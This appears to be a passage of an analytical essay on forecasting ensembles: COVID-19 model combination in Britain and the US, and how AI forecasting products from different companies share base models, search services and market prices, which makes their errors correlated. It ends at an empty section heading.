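On 31 March the White House projected 100,000 to 240,000 American deaths if people kept to the distancing guidelines, according to PBS's *Trump warns of 'rough' times ahead with new projected pandemic death toll* (2020). Imperial's projection of 2.2 million is consistent with this because it assumed no measures. Both projections assume a particular policy, as do the climate scenarios that central banks use, whereas a forecast has to allow for policies that governments might adopt.

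Suppose a model projects 1,000 deaths in a city if nothing changes and 400 if the schools close. The schools close and 600 people die. The second projection was 200 too low, while the first remains untested. For the same reason, the actual death toll can't show whether the projection of 510,000 deaths was right. A fairer test would be to rerun the model with the restrictions that Britain imposed, much as the Bank of England reran its inflation forecast with actual energy prices. The public inquiry's estimate also depends on an epidemic that nobody can observe. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, modelling showed that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England.

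*Chapter 5* (2023), the modelling chapter of an official British report on the pandemic, states that models "do not and cannot predict what is going to happen". This is reasonable for scenarios that run for months and depend on future policy, but less convincing for the committee's short-term projections, which extended current trends by a few weeks. A hospital manager who uses such a projection to plan next week's beds is treating it as a forecast, and can soon check whether it was accurate.

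### How Britain combined its models

At first SPI-M-O reached its consensus through discussion. From about May 2020 it combined the groups' estimates statistically, using at least three models and often more than ten. A team of government defence scientists could do this within hours, according to the IMA's *The Good of the Many* (2022). The best-known result was R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1.

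Manley, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*, explain the calculation. Each group submits a range for R, and the method treats its central estimate as a sum of three parts:

estimate = common value + the model's own deviation + random error

The method estimates the spread of the deviations, gives each model equal weight and produces a range for the common value. The team then rounds the range outward to one decimal place. Few countries formally combined models. New Zealand and Italy compared several without doing so, while Norway and Germany each used a single model to estimate R.

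The calculation treats the models' errors as independent. If the errors of ten equally good models have a correlation of 0.5, the published range will be less than half as wide as it should be, ignoring rounding.

Manley and colleagues found that the combined R for April to December 2021 changed little when they altered the weights or the number of models. That is reassuring about those choices, but the combined R would also have changed little if every model had the same bias. The variety of data offers better protection against a shared bias. Some models used reported cases, which depend on how many people get tested, and others used hospital admissions, which depend less on testing.

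However, Sherratt (2024) found, in a doctoral thesis on collaborative modelling, that combining such different estimates may make outbreaks harder to detect. Suppose infections are rising among young adults, who seldom need hospital care. Models that use cases might estimate R at 1.3, and models that use hospital admissions might estimate it at 0.9. The average of 1.1 makes the new outbreak look mild.

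Waiting for agreement also takes time. Imperial published an estimate of the fatality rate on 11 February 2020, but SPI-M-O did not include one in its consensus until after 1 March. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows about 27-fold in those 19 days. Ferguson, who was defending his own group's work, attributes the delay to the committee's wish for comparable estimates from several independent groups. A single early estimate can easily be wrong, but comparing it with others is less useful if they arrive after the decision.

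### How the American hub worked

A forecast hub is a project that collects forecasts from many teams in one format, scores them and publishes a combined forecast. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. For deaths, it worked as follows:

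1. Each week, teams submitted forecasts for every state for at least the next four weeks. The hub asked for forecasts that allowed for all possible changes in policy and behaviour, but most models still assumed a particular course.
2. A full forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, values that the death count should fall below with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%.
3. The hub combined the forecasts one quantile at a time. At first it took the average, but from late July 2020 it used the median, which a single wild forecast can hardly move.
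4. Researchers later compared the forecasts with reported deaths, and with a baseline that simply repeated the latest week's count.

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) measured the absolute error of each team's central forecast and its weighted interval score, which also accounts for the stated uncertainty. This score adds the width of a forecast range to a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. If a team gives a 50% chance of 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, that range scores 20 for its width plus a penalty of 40. A team therefore gains from a narrow range only if the outcome usually falls inside it.

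The table shows the results for April 2020 to November 2021, relative to the baseline. The 28 models include the baseline and the ensemble.

| Forecast of deaths | Absolute error | Weighted interval score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-change baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median of 28 models | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Best single model | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ensemble | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The ensemble was much better than a typical model but hardly better than the best one. The models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was receding. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time.

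### Failures at turning points

Forecasts of cases did worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* and found that only seven of 22 models beat the no-change baseline at the state level. As cases surged in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasts' 95% ranges contained the actual number less than half the time.

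The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 because of these repeated failures. Its final set was the worst, with case counts in most places falling outside the ensemble's 95% range at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead.

Death forecasters had an early signal because cases rise before deaths do. Case forecasters had no equally clear signal, and most of their models left out behaviour change, a major cause of turning points. Only three of 26 assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period. In the growing and receding phases, the baseline beat most teams even though it always predicts no change, because it allowed for more uncertainty.

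A few models have predicted a change in the trend of cases. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes two detailed simulations that correctly predicted a fall in Polish cases in early 2021. Both teams had drawn heavily on experience with earlier Polish restrictions. This rare success suggests that local knowledge can supply information that most models lack.

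### How similar the models' errors were

Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, argue that the hub's ensemble gained so little because its members made the same mistakes. They found an average error correlation of about 0.60 among a selection of case models between July 2020 and December 2022. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average within a cluster was 0.82, and with four clusters it was 0.91. Many pairs exceeded 0.95. They attribute the shared errors to a narrow range of methods, the same data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and a system that rewards each team for its own accuracy.

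These correlations probably overstate how far the models shared avoidable mistakes. Dudley and Eisenberg subtracted the actual number of cases from each forecast, so a surge that nobody could have foreseen counts as an error for every model. They also had to compare different pairs over different periods, because teams joined and left. Unforeseeable events are less likely to explain the tight clusters, since they affect models in every cluster.

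Dudley and Eisenberg overestimate how much independence would reduce forecast error. They imagine 28 unbiased, independent models that each have an error of 0.95 relative to the baseline, and divide 0.95 by 28 to conclude that the average of the models would have an error of only 0.03. Averaging 28 independent forecasts divides the variance by 28, but the typical absolute error falls only by the square root of 28, or about 5.3, so the correct result is about 0.18.

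The averaging formula for the effective number of models gives the results for other correlations. The last column uses the hub's median error of 0.87 instead of 0.95.

| Error correlation | Effective number of 28 models | Ensemble error if each scores 0.95 | Ensemble error if each scores 0.87 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 28 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
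| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Their main argument still holds after the correction. Independent models would have done far better than the actual ensemble, and at a correlation of 0.6 the 28 models are equivalent to only about 1.6 independent ones.

The 0.68 in the table is close to the ensemble's actual error of 0.66, but this is weak confirmation. The correlation of 0.6 comes from case forecasts and the 0.66 from death forecasts, and errors in death forecasts may be more or less correlated than errors in case forecasts. The real models also differed in accuracy, many were probably biased, and the hub mostly used a median instead of an average.

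### The case for the ensemble

Dudley and Eisenberg stress that the ensemble was only 1% more accurate than the best single model, but nobody knew in April 2020 which model that would be, and different models led in different phases. An agency that chose one of the 28 at random had an even chance of an error of 0.87 or more. The ensemble was the only model that beat the baseline in every location and the only one that ranked in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but that matters little to an agency that mainly wants to avoid very bad forecasts.

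The same is true of influenza. Dudley and Eisenberg report that the ensemble in the CDC's influenza forecasting project ranked second in 2021 and fifth of 17 models in 2022. They accept that ensembles are stable, but want hubs to also reward teams for what they add to the combined forecast.

This kind of reliability protects an agency from choosing a poor model, but much less from a wave that nearly all the models miss. If fifty state health departments plan their hospital staffing from the same ensemble, they can all be short of nurses in the same week and have none to lend one another. Lopez and colleagues therefore advise users to consult a broad set of indicators rather than case forecasts alone.

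### Newer hubs and models written by AI

Forecast hubs have continued to spread since the pandemic. Dudley and Eisenberg list one for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants and older people, and another in development that will forecast respiratory diseases for individual metropolitan areas. More hubs may not bring more variety, since a team can submit much the same method to each.

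AI systems can now write forecasting models. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Google researchers describe a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a search procedure chooses the best-scoring versions to rewrite further. It produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations better than the CDC's ensemble in a test on past data.

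This makes accurate models much easier to produce, but a search for the best score rewards accuracy without regard to independence, the same weakness that Dudley and Eisenberg see in hubs. Fourteen programs that one system has tuned on the same data may make very similar errors. In an ensemble that takes the unweighted median of its models' forecasts, they could outweigh a smaller number of models that work differently. Cramer and colleagues scored only one model per team, but limiting an ensemble in a similar way would not help if many teams used the same AI system to write their models.

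## What language model forecasters from different suppliers have in common

Language models can also make forecasts themselves, without writing a separate forecasting program. Several companies now offer such forecasts, and the best systems are about as accurate as very good human forecasters. Two companies' products may use the same base model, search service and market prices, so an institution that consults both may not get independent opinions.

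### How accurate the systems are

ForecastBench is the only continuing test of AI forecasters that compares them with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from forecasting platforms. These platforms include prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. They included the top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

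For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41. If its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one about 41% of the time. The p-values for the others were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results do not establish a difference in accuracy, but they don't rule one out.

The human forecasts date from July 2024. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, explains that the superforecasters and the latest models have answered no questions in common, so the benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Without common questions, the benchmark also can't show whether superforecasters and AI systems make the same mistakes.

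Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that language models match superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. It also argues that many of the questions differ from those decision-makers ask. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its first objection is hard to dismiss because its own earlier research found that teams forecast better than individuals.

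Tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. About a month earlier, AI systems had held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the competing companies, but he compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot.

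Metaculus also runs FutureEval, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots (automated forecasters). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

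The top language model forecasters are close to the best human forecasters, though it isn't clear whether the systems or the humans are ahead. The systems are accurate enough that many institutions could reasonably rely on them, so it is important to know what they share.

### From question to probability

The hedge fund Bridgewater has published an unusually full description of a forecasting system. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe how it answers a question such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June:

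1. The harness gives the question to ten copies of a base model, by default OpenAI's o3.
2. Each copy searches the news through an outside provider. It reads the results, decides what to look up next and continues until it has enough evidence.
3. Each copy gives a probability and its reasons. The ten answers can differ considerably because one copy may miss an important article or start from the wrong historical frequency.
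4. Another language model, the supervisor, looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to settle them. If it has high confidence in its revised forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. Otherwise the average stands.
5. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

The team measured how much each part helped on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Version | Brier score |
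| --- | --- |
| Without search | 0.1230 |
| One answer, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten answers, with search | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 |

The difference between the full system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant. The questions had already been resolved, so the system's searches could sometimes turn up the answer, but the team estimated that only about 1.65% of search results revealed later information.

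Two other developers have described their methods in less detail. Bastani and colleagues asked the leading outside teams on ForecastBench how their systems worked in late 2025.

| Step | Bridgewater | Cassi | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Outside provider, not named | Tavily, an outside search service | Web search and posts on X |
| Base model | o3 | o3 and GPT-5 | Early version of Grok 4.20 |
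| Combination | Average, or the supervisor's forecast | A language model reads the reasoning and gives a final forecast | Average of eight forecasts |
| Last adjustment | Formula that moves forecasts away from 50% | Review if the forecast differs greatly from the market price | None described |

Bridgewater and Cassi are separate companies, but their forecasting systems both used the language model o3. The systems searched for information and combined answers differently, but a customer who consulted both would have got largely the same judgement of the evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi had improved its system by July 2026 but kept the general design.

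Developers can also share prompts and code. In early 2025 Metaculus gave competitors in its bot tournament a simple template, and its own bot, which ran that template with OpenAI's o1, won. Competitors who kept the template would all have prompted their base models in much the same way.

A different harness can still change the results a good deal. In the same tournament, one hobbyist's bot finished eighth using only GPT-4o and its smaller version, while the template with GPT-4o finished 44th, second to last. The two bots shared a base model, but they must have given different forecasts to score so differently.

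### Many products, few base models

Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its spring 2026 tournament and found that the ten highest-ranked bots whose makers replied all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model for their final forecasts. Nine of them used GPT-5.4. By comparison, 63% of the large commercial insurers in Bermuda used the AIR catastrophe model in 2024, alone or with RMS.

The two figures measure different things, since some of these bots combined several models and the ten were chosen because they did well. The survey covered 48 participants in a tournament with 173 bots, 62 of which Metaculus ran itself. It is therefore evidence that successful bots depended on one supplier that spring, but not that the whole industry does. The leaders on ForecastBench were more varied, because xAI used its own model and Google DeepMind presumably did too.

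Developers have a good reason to choose the same base model. When Alur and colleagues tested six models in the same harness on questions from prediction markets, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.1195 and o3 scored 0.1242, where lower is better. The next best model scored 0.1404. A developer who wanted the most accurate product would have chosen one of the first two. Bridgewater preferred o3 because Sonnet's more recent training data might have included hints about the outcomes.

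The tournament results don't give developers much reason to mix suppliers either. In the Metaculus survey, bots that used GPT-5.4 tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42), while using several models was not clearly related to score (−0.10). Neither result was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features. But a developer who saw these numbers would probably switch to GPT-5.4 before adding a second supplier.

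The harness may also matter less in future. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (November 2026) estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, many institutions may ask a chatbot instead, and lose whatever variety the specialised companies' different harnesses provide.

### The same searches and the same prices

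Forecasting systems need current news, because a base model's training ends months before anyone uses it. Two systems with different base models can both miss an event if they depend on the same search service and it hasn't found the relevant article. They can also make the same error if they retrieve different reports that all repeat one mistaken story from a news agency.

The choice of search provider measurably affects forecast accuracy. Alur and colleagues compared two search services using the same base model, which chose its own searches. The Brier score was 0.1140 with one and 0.1182 with the other, so about half of the benefit of searching depended on the provider. If every developer bought the better service, their forecasts would improve, but they would all miss the same news.

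Metaculus found no search provider that was clearly better than the others, so developers have no obvious choice to converge on yet. But many providers may share some gaps. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters can't always read web pages that people can, especially pages that depend on JavaScript, a language that runs programs in the browser. If an election commission publishes its results on such a page, all the AI forecasters may have to rely on older news.

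Prediction market prices link the systems more directly. ForecastBench shows participants the price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculated how much seeing the price helps in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own simple runs scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged.

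Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, no entry did significantly better than the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. In one leading anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. That system may have copied the price, but a good independent forecaster would also often agree with a good market.

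Each developer has good reason to use the market price. On 76 market questions, using it improved the score of Alur and colleagues' system from 0.085 to 0.075 (lower is better), while the price alone scored 0.096. Cassi improved its overall score by nearly 0.01 by reviewing forecasts that differed greatly from the market.

When a market price is wrong, forecasters that adjust toward it share part of its error. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing, but the market price implies 20%. Five AI systems study the evidence separately and estimate 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. Each then moves halfway toward the market's figure, which gives 30%, 32.5%, 35%, 37.5% and 40%. The estimates are now closer together, but their average has fallen from the correct 50% to 35%. This shared bias of −15 percentage points comes entirely from the market price.

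Good Judgment describes a case of this dependence. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on past interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, and it did about as well as the market. According to its explanation of one forecast, the system had relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Such a system can't give an investor much warning that the market is wrong. Prices could become a weaker check if AI systems trade in the same markets, because one system's mistake could then move the price that the others use.

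Human forecasters partly rely on the same sources. The superforecasters on ForecastBench also saw the market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information. A bank that asks a human expert to check an AI forecast may therefore get a second judgement based on much the same evidence.

### What training gives all the models

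Base models from different companies learn from overlapping text, since much of it comes from the public web. This shared knowledge can make all their forecasts correct. If three models have learned that governments rarely default on debt in their own currency, they will all give such a default a low probability, and an institution gains nothing by adding a fourth model that hasn't learned this.

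Models share a gap when they lack the same fact or make the same mistake in reasoning. One possible example Alexander gives is conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. About a year before his article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on these questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still worse at them than top superforecasters. A finance ministry that compares policies asks mostly conditional questions, so a model's good results on ordinary questions may not show much about how well it will answer the ministry's.

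The second example is AI progress. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one within months. A single miss is weak evidence of bias, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but a series of errors in the same direction suggests a shared bias. This bias can't come only from the way language models are trained, because the human forecasters had it too.

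Models from different suppliers may also acquire the same bias after their main training, when companies train them to give answers that human raters prefer. Alur and colleagues suspect that this makes models too cautious, so that they might give a 60% forecast for an event with a true chance of 85%. In one of their examples, a model lowered its estimate of the chance that a swimming record would survive the next month from 98% to 97%, to allow for unlikely events such as a record swim in a time trial. Two companies that shared no data could still produce the same bias if both companies' raters prefer cautious answers.

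Bridgewater corrects for this with a formula:

new forecast = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

Here p is the original forecast, and a is √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, one of 70% becomes 81%, and 50% stays the same. The formula lowered the average Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a large improvement. But it increases the error when the original forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. If an event with a 70% forecast doesn't happen, the squared error rises from 0.49 to 0.66, and this increase will be the same in every system that applies the formula to that forecast.

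The correction, which moves forecasts away from 50%, may already be out of date. Cassi doesn't use it because it finds current models' probabilities fairly accurate. In the spring Metaculus survey, bots that made this kind of correction tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30, again not significant after adjusting for multiple tests). If developers kept a correction that suited the models of 2025 after changing the base model, many systems could become overconfident at the same time.

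### Updates and outages

When a supplier replaces a base model, every product that uses it can change at once. Suppose ten investment firms use products built on a model that puts the chance of a debt crisis in some country at 10%, and its successor puts it at 20%. All ten firms see the estimated risk double overnight, although nothing has happened in the country. If they sell the country's bonds, other investors may take the falling price as a sign of bad news.

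Upgrading to a newer model may not improve forecasts either. In Alur and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.1412, which was worse than the older o3's 0.1242. The comparison used only one harness and one set of questions, and a developer might have closed the gap by adapting the prompts to the new model. But every firm that accepted the update automatically would have received worse forecasts without any error message.

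The best protection is to run both the old and new models on the same questions for a few weeks. This requires the supplier to keep the old model available. Firms could also switch on different dates, which would at least spread out any sales.

Outages are easier to notice than bad updates, unless only one part of the system fails. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues tested their system on 64 live prediction market questions. Its Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The sample is small, and losing search hurt accuracy far less on ForecastBench. Even so, if a search service fails and the harness doesn't detect the failure, the base model may still give a confident answer based on old information. All the products that use the service could then be wrong together while appearing to work normally.

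### Who uses the forecasts

The evidence that AI forecasts are accurate is much stronger than the evidence that institutions act on them. Bridgewater built a system to forecast economic and political questions that matter to investors, but its technical report covers the system's accuracy, not investment results. In Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), founders of forecasting companies claim to have made trading profits. This suggests that some people trade on AI forecasts, but it doesn't show how much money is involved.

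Good Judgment uses AI throughout its work, from writing questions to producing reports, and keeps people involved in every client forecast. It has not found language models to match its superforecasters in this work, though it describes its sample as small.

In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, shows AI predictions from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts. Readers would need to know each company's base model and sources to judge how much any agreement among the three means.

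Institutions may have been slow to act on AI forecasts partly because a probability alone is of limited use. As de Neufville argues, decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances. AI systems can answer many of these questions cheaply. If the answers make AI forecasts more useful, more decisions will depend on the same few base models.

### What supervisors can see

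Financial supervisors worry about this kind of dependence, but the Financial Stability Board found that few of them collect data on it. The Bank of England's scenario, in which many banks' models contain the same faulty component, closely matches the situation with forecasting products because the banks don't need to share a direct supplier.

Suppose three banks each buy forecasts from a different company, but all three companies use the same base model and two also use the same search service. A supervisor who asks only for the suppliers' names will find no concentration, even though the banks are far less independent than they appear. The Board's proposal to count how many institutions use each pre-trained model would reveal the shared base model but not the shared search service.

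The banks may not know the answers themselves. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 papers on tests of AI systems that found large gaps in what researchers disclosed, including in their descriptions of the harness. If researchers leave out such details, companies with trade secrets to protect are unlikely to volunteer them. A bank could require its supplier to name the base model, the search services and any market prices used, and to give notice before changing them.

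## How closely language models' forecasts and errors agree

A bank can know which base models, search services and market prices its suppliers use without knowing how often their forecasts will be wrong together. Researchers have begun to measure this by asking models from different companies the same questions. Much of their evidence is indirect because it concerns exam answers, estimates of known quantities or simulated trades. Some studies of actual forecasts compare only the models' probabilities, not their errors.

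### Three models and 568 questions

Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received the question with some background and answered with a single probability, without searching for news. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. By the averaging formula, three equally accurate models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro reports 1.3, which is the limit for any number of such models.

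The models also shared a bias, which the correlation does not measure. They overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, so the average of their forecasts was about 11 points too high.

The 0.77 is hard to interpret because each error includes the luck of the outcome, which is the same for all three models. Spiro's figures allow a rough correction, with the Metaculus crowd as the reference forecast:

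1. Without its average bias, a typical model's error has a variance of about 0.162. A correlation of 0.77 means that two models have about 0.125 of this in common.
2. The crowd's Brier score was 0.084. If the crowd made no avoidable mistakes, this is the part that comes from luck.
3. Subtracting the luck leaves each model with about 0.078, of which 0.041 is common to both. The correlation between their mistakes is then about 0.5.

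If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three models are worth 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation could be higher, since the crowd presumably made some of the same mistakes as the models, and this method counts those as luck. But the crowd could also follow the news, so part of the 0.5 may come from information that none of the models had. Even so, the models' errors seem to have had a good deal in common beyond luck.

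Spiro also compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that an earlier paper found among human forecasters, and concludes that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated. This comparison is unreliable because the human forecasters weren't answering the same questions as the models. If two people each added independent mistakes with a variance of 0.02 to the Metaculus crowd's forecasts, the correlation between their errors would be 0.084/0.104, or about 0.81, even though they shared no avoidable mistakes. A fair comparison would need individual Metaculus users' forecasts on the same 568 questions.

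### Remembered answers

Models' training data may include the outcomes of old questions. Spiro found 154 questions on which all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78. This filter catches only questions whose outcomes all three models may have learned in training. If only GPT-4o had learned an election result, the question stayed in the data and made the models look less alike than they are when forecasting outcomes they haven't learned.

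Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared older and newer questions directly. They gave four Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, again without search. The table shows the correlations between the models' squared errors.

| Pairs of models | Questions resolved by the end of 2024 | Questions resolved from 30 June 2025 |
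| --- | --- | --- |
| Two Claude models | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| The two Qwen models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| One Claude and one Qwen | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| All pairs | 0.42 | 0.62 |

A likely explanation is that each model has memorized different past events, which spreads their errors over different questions. When no model has memorized the outcome, their forecasts all stay close to how often such events usually happen. The Qwen models fit this explanation, since Li and colleagues report that both sets of questions came after those models' training and that the correlation between the models hardly changed. If the explanation is right, tests on old questions understate how similar the models' forecasts of future events will be.

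The later questions aren't a clean test either, because the training data of three of the four Claude models ran past 30 June 2025, in one case until January 2026, according to the paper's dates. Squared errors also depend partly on luck. If two models answer 20% to every question, both have a squared error of 0.04 when the event doesn't happen and 0.64 when it does, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even if 20% is the correct probability every time.

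A poor average forecast is better evidence that models share mistakes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, put questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, to 15 models without search. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended, the models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Weak models weren't the main reason, since the ten commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro, scored 0.312 on their own.

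Luck can't easily explain such a score. A forecaster who knew the true chance of every event would expect a score of 0.25 at worst. If the 15 models' errors had been unbiased and independent, averaging would have removed most of them and brought the score close to that forecaster's. So the models must have erred in the same direction on many questions, although with only 94 questions, some of the gap could be due to chance.

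### Similar forecasts and similar mistakes

A model cannot have memorised the result of an event that has not happened yet. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before each match began. The forecasts came from seven models from seven companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw. When two models forecast the same match under the same conditions, the correlation between their probabilities was 0.943 on average.

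Averaging the seven forecasts barely improved accuracy. The study used a three-outcome Brier score, on which a perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast that gives each outcome a one-third probability scores 0.67. A day before the match, a typical model scored about 0.52, and the averaged forecast scored only 0.0047 better than the models' mean score, an improvement of less than 1%. By Krogh and Vedelsby's relation, that gain equals the models' disagreement.

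Two models can make similar forecasts without making similar errors. Suppose the favourites in three matches have true chances of winning of 80%, 60% and 40%, and both models forecast those numbers. The correlation between their forecasts is 1, and neither model has made an error. If both had forecast 90%, 70% and 50%, the correlation would still be 1, but both would overestimate each chance by 10 percentage points.

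The bookmakers' odds suggest that the World Cup was closer to the first case. Two hours before kick-off, Gemini scored 0.497 with web search and the bookmakers' consensus scored 0.498. If those odds are about as good as football forecasts get, the models had few large mistakes to share. But the models may have relied on the odds. Their explanations mentioned odds or markets 60 percentage points more often with web search than without it, so a mistake by the bookmakers could have affected every model. A better measure would subtract the odds from each model's probabilities and correlate the differences. Schröder and colleagues have published the forecasts and results, so anyone can attempt this.

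Some models from different companies forecast more alike than others. Aitchison and colleagues compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, using research they had gathered in advance. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, all from different companies, gave very similar probabilities. Grok 4 and a model the team had trained for forecasting gave probabilities less similar to Gemini's. These similarities are again between forecasts, not errors.

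### Mistakes on questions with known answers

Mistakes are easier to separate from luck on exam questions than in forecasts, because the right answer already exists when the model responds. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, but some pairs agreed much more often. A model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost none. This suggests a common origin, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

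Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found a lower figure between model families. The models chose between a true answer and a false one on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the questions were not forecasts, despite the paper's title. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same small model and 0.40 between models from four different families. At those correlations, ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 and 2.2 independent ones, respectively.

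After preference training, which teaches a model to give the answers that people prefer, the correlation between copies of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. This supports the suspicion that such training reduces variety, but it does not show that models from different companies become more alike.

Numerical estimates resemble forecasts somewhat more closely, because their errors vary in size as well as direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič had 15 openly available models estimate 529 quantities and measured each error in powers of ten. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Using different models helped, but even an unlimited number of models with that 0.59 correlation would be worth only about 1.7 models with independent errors. Models from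 the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

All 15 models gave estimates that were too close to a middle value of roughly two million, so they overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This bias explains only part of the similarity in their errors. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it and limited the influence of extreme quantities, the models' average errors on each question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69.

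In the same study, teams of models also read one another's answers and revised their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error its members shared had hardly changed. Having several copies of a model discuss a forecast until they agree may therefore produce a confident consensus that is no more accurate than their first answers. Most of the 15 models were small, and the quantities they estimated were fixed facts, so a forecasting system that looks up new evidence between rounds could do better.

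### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

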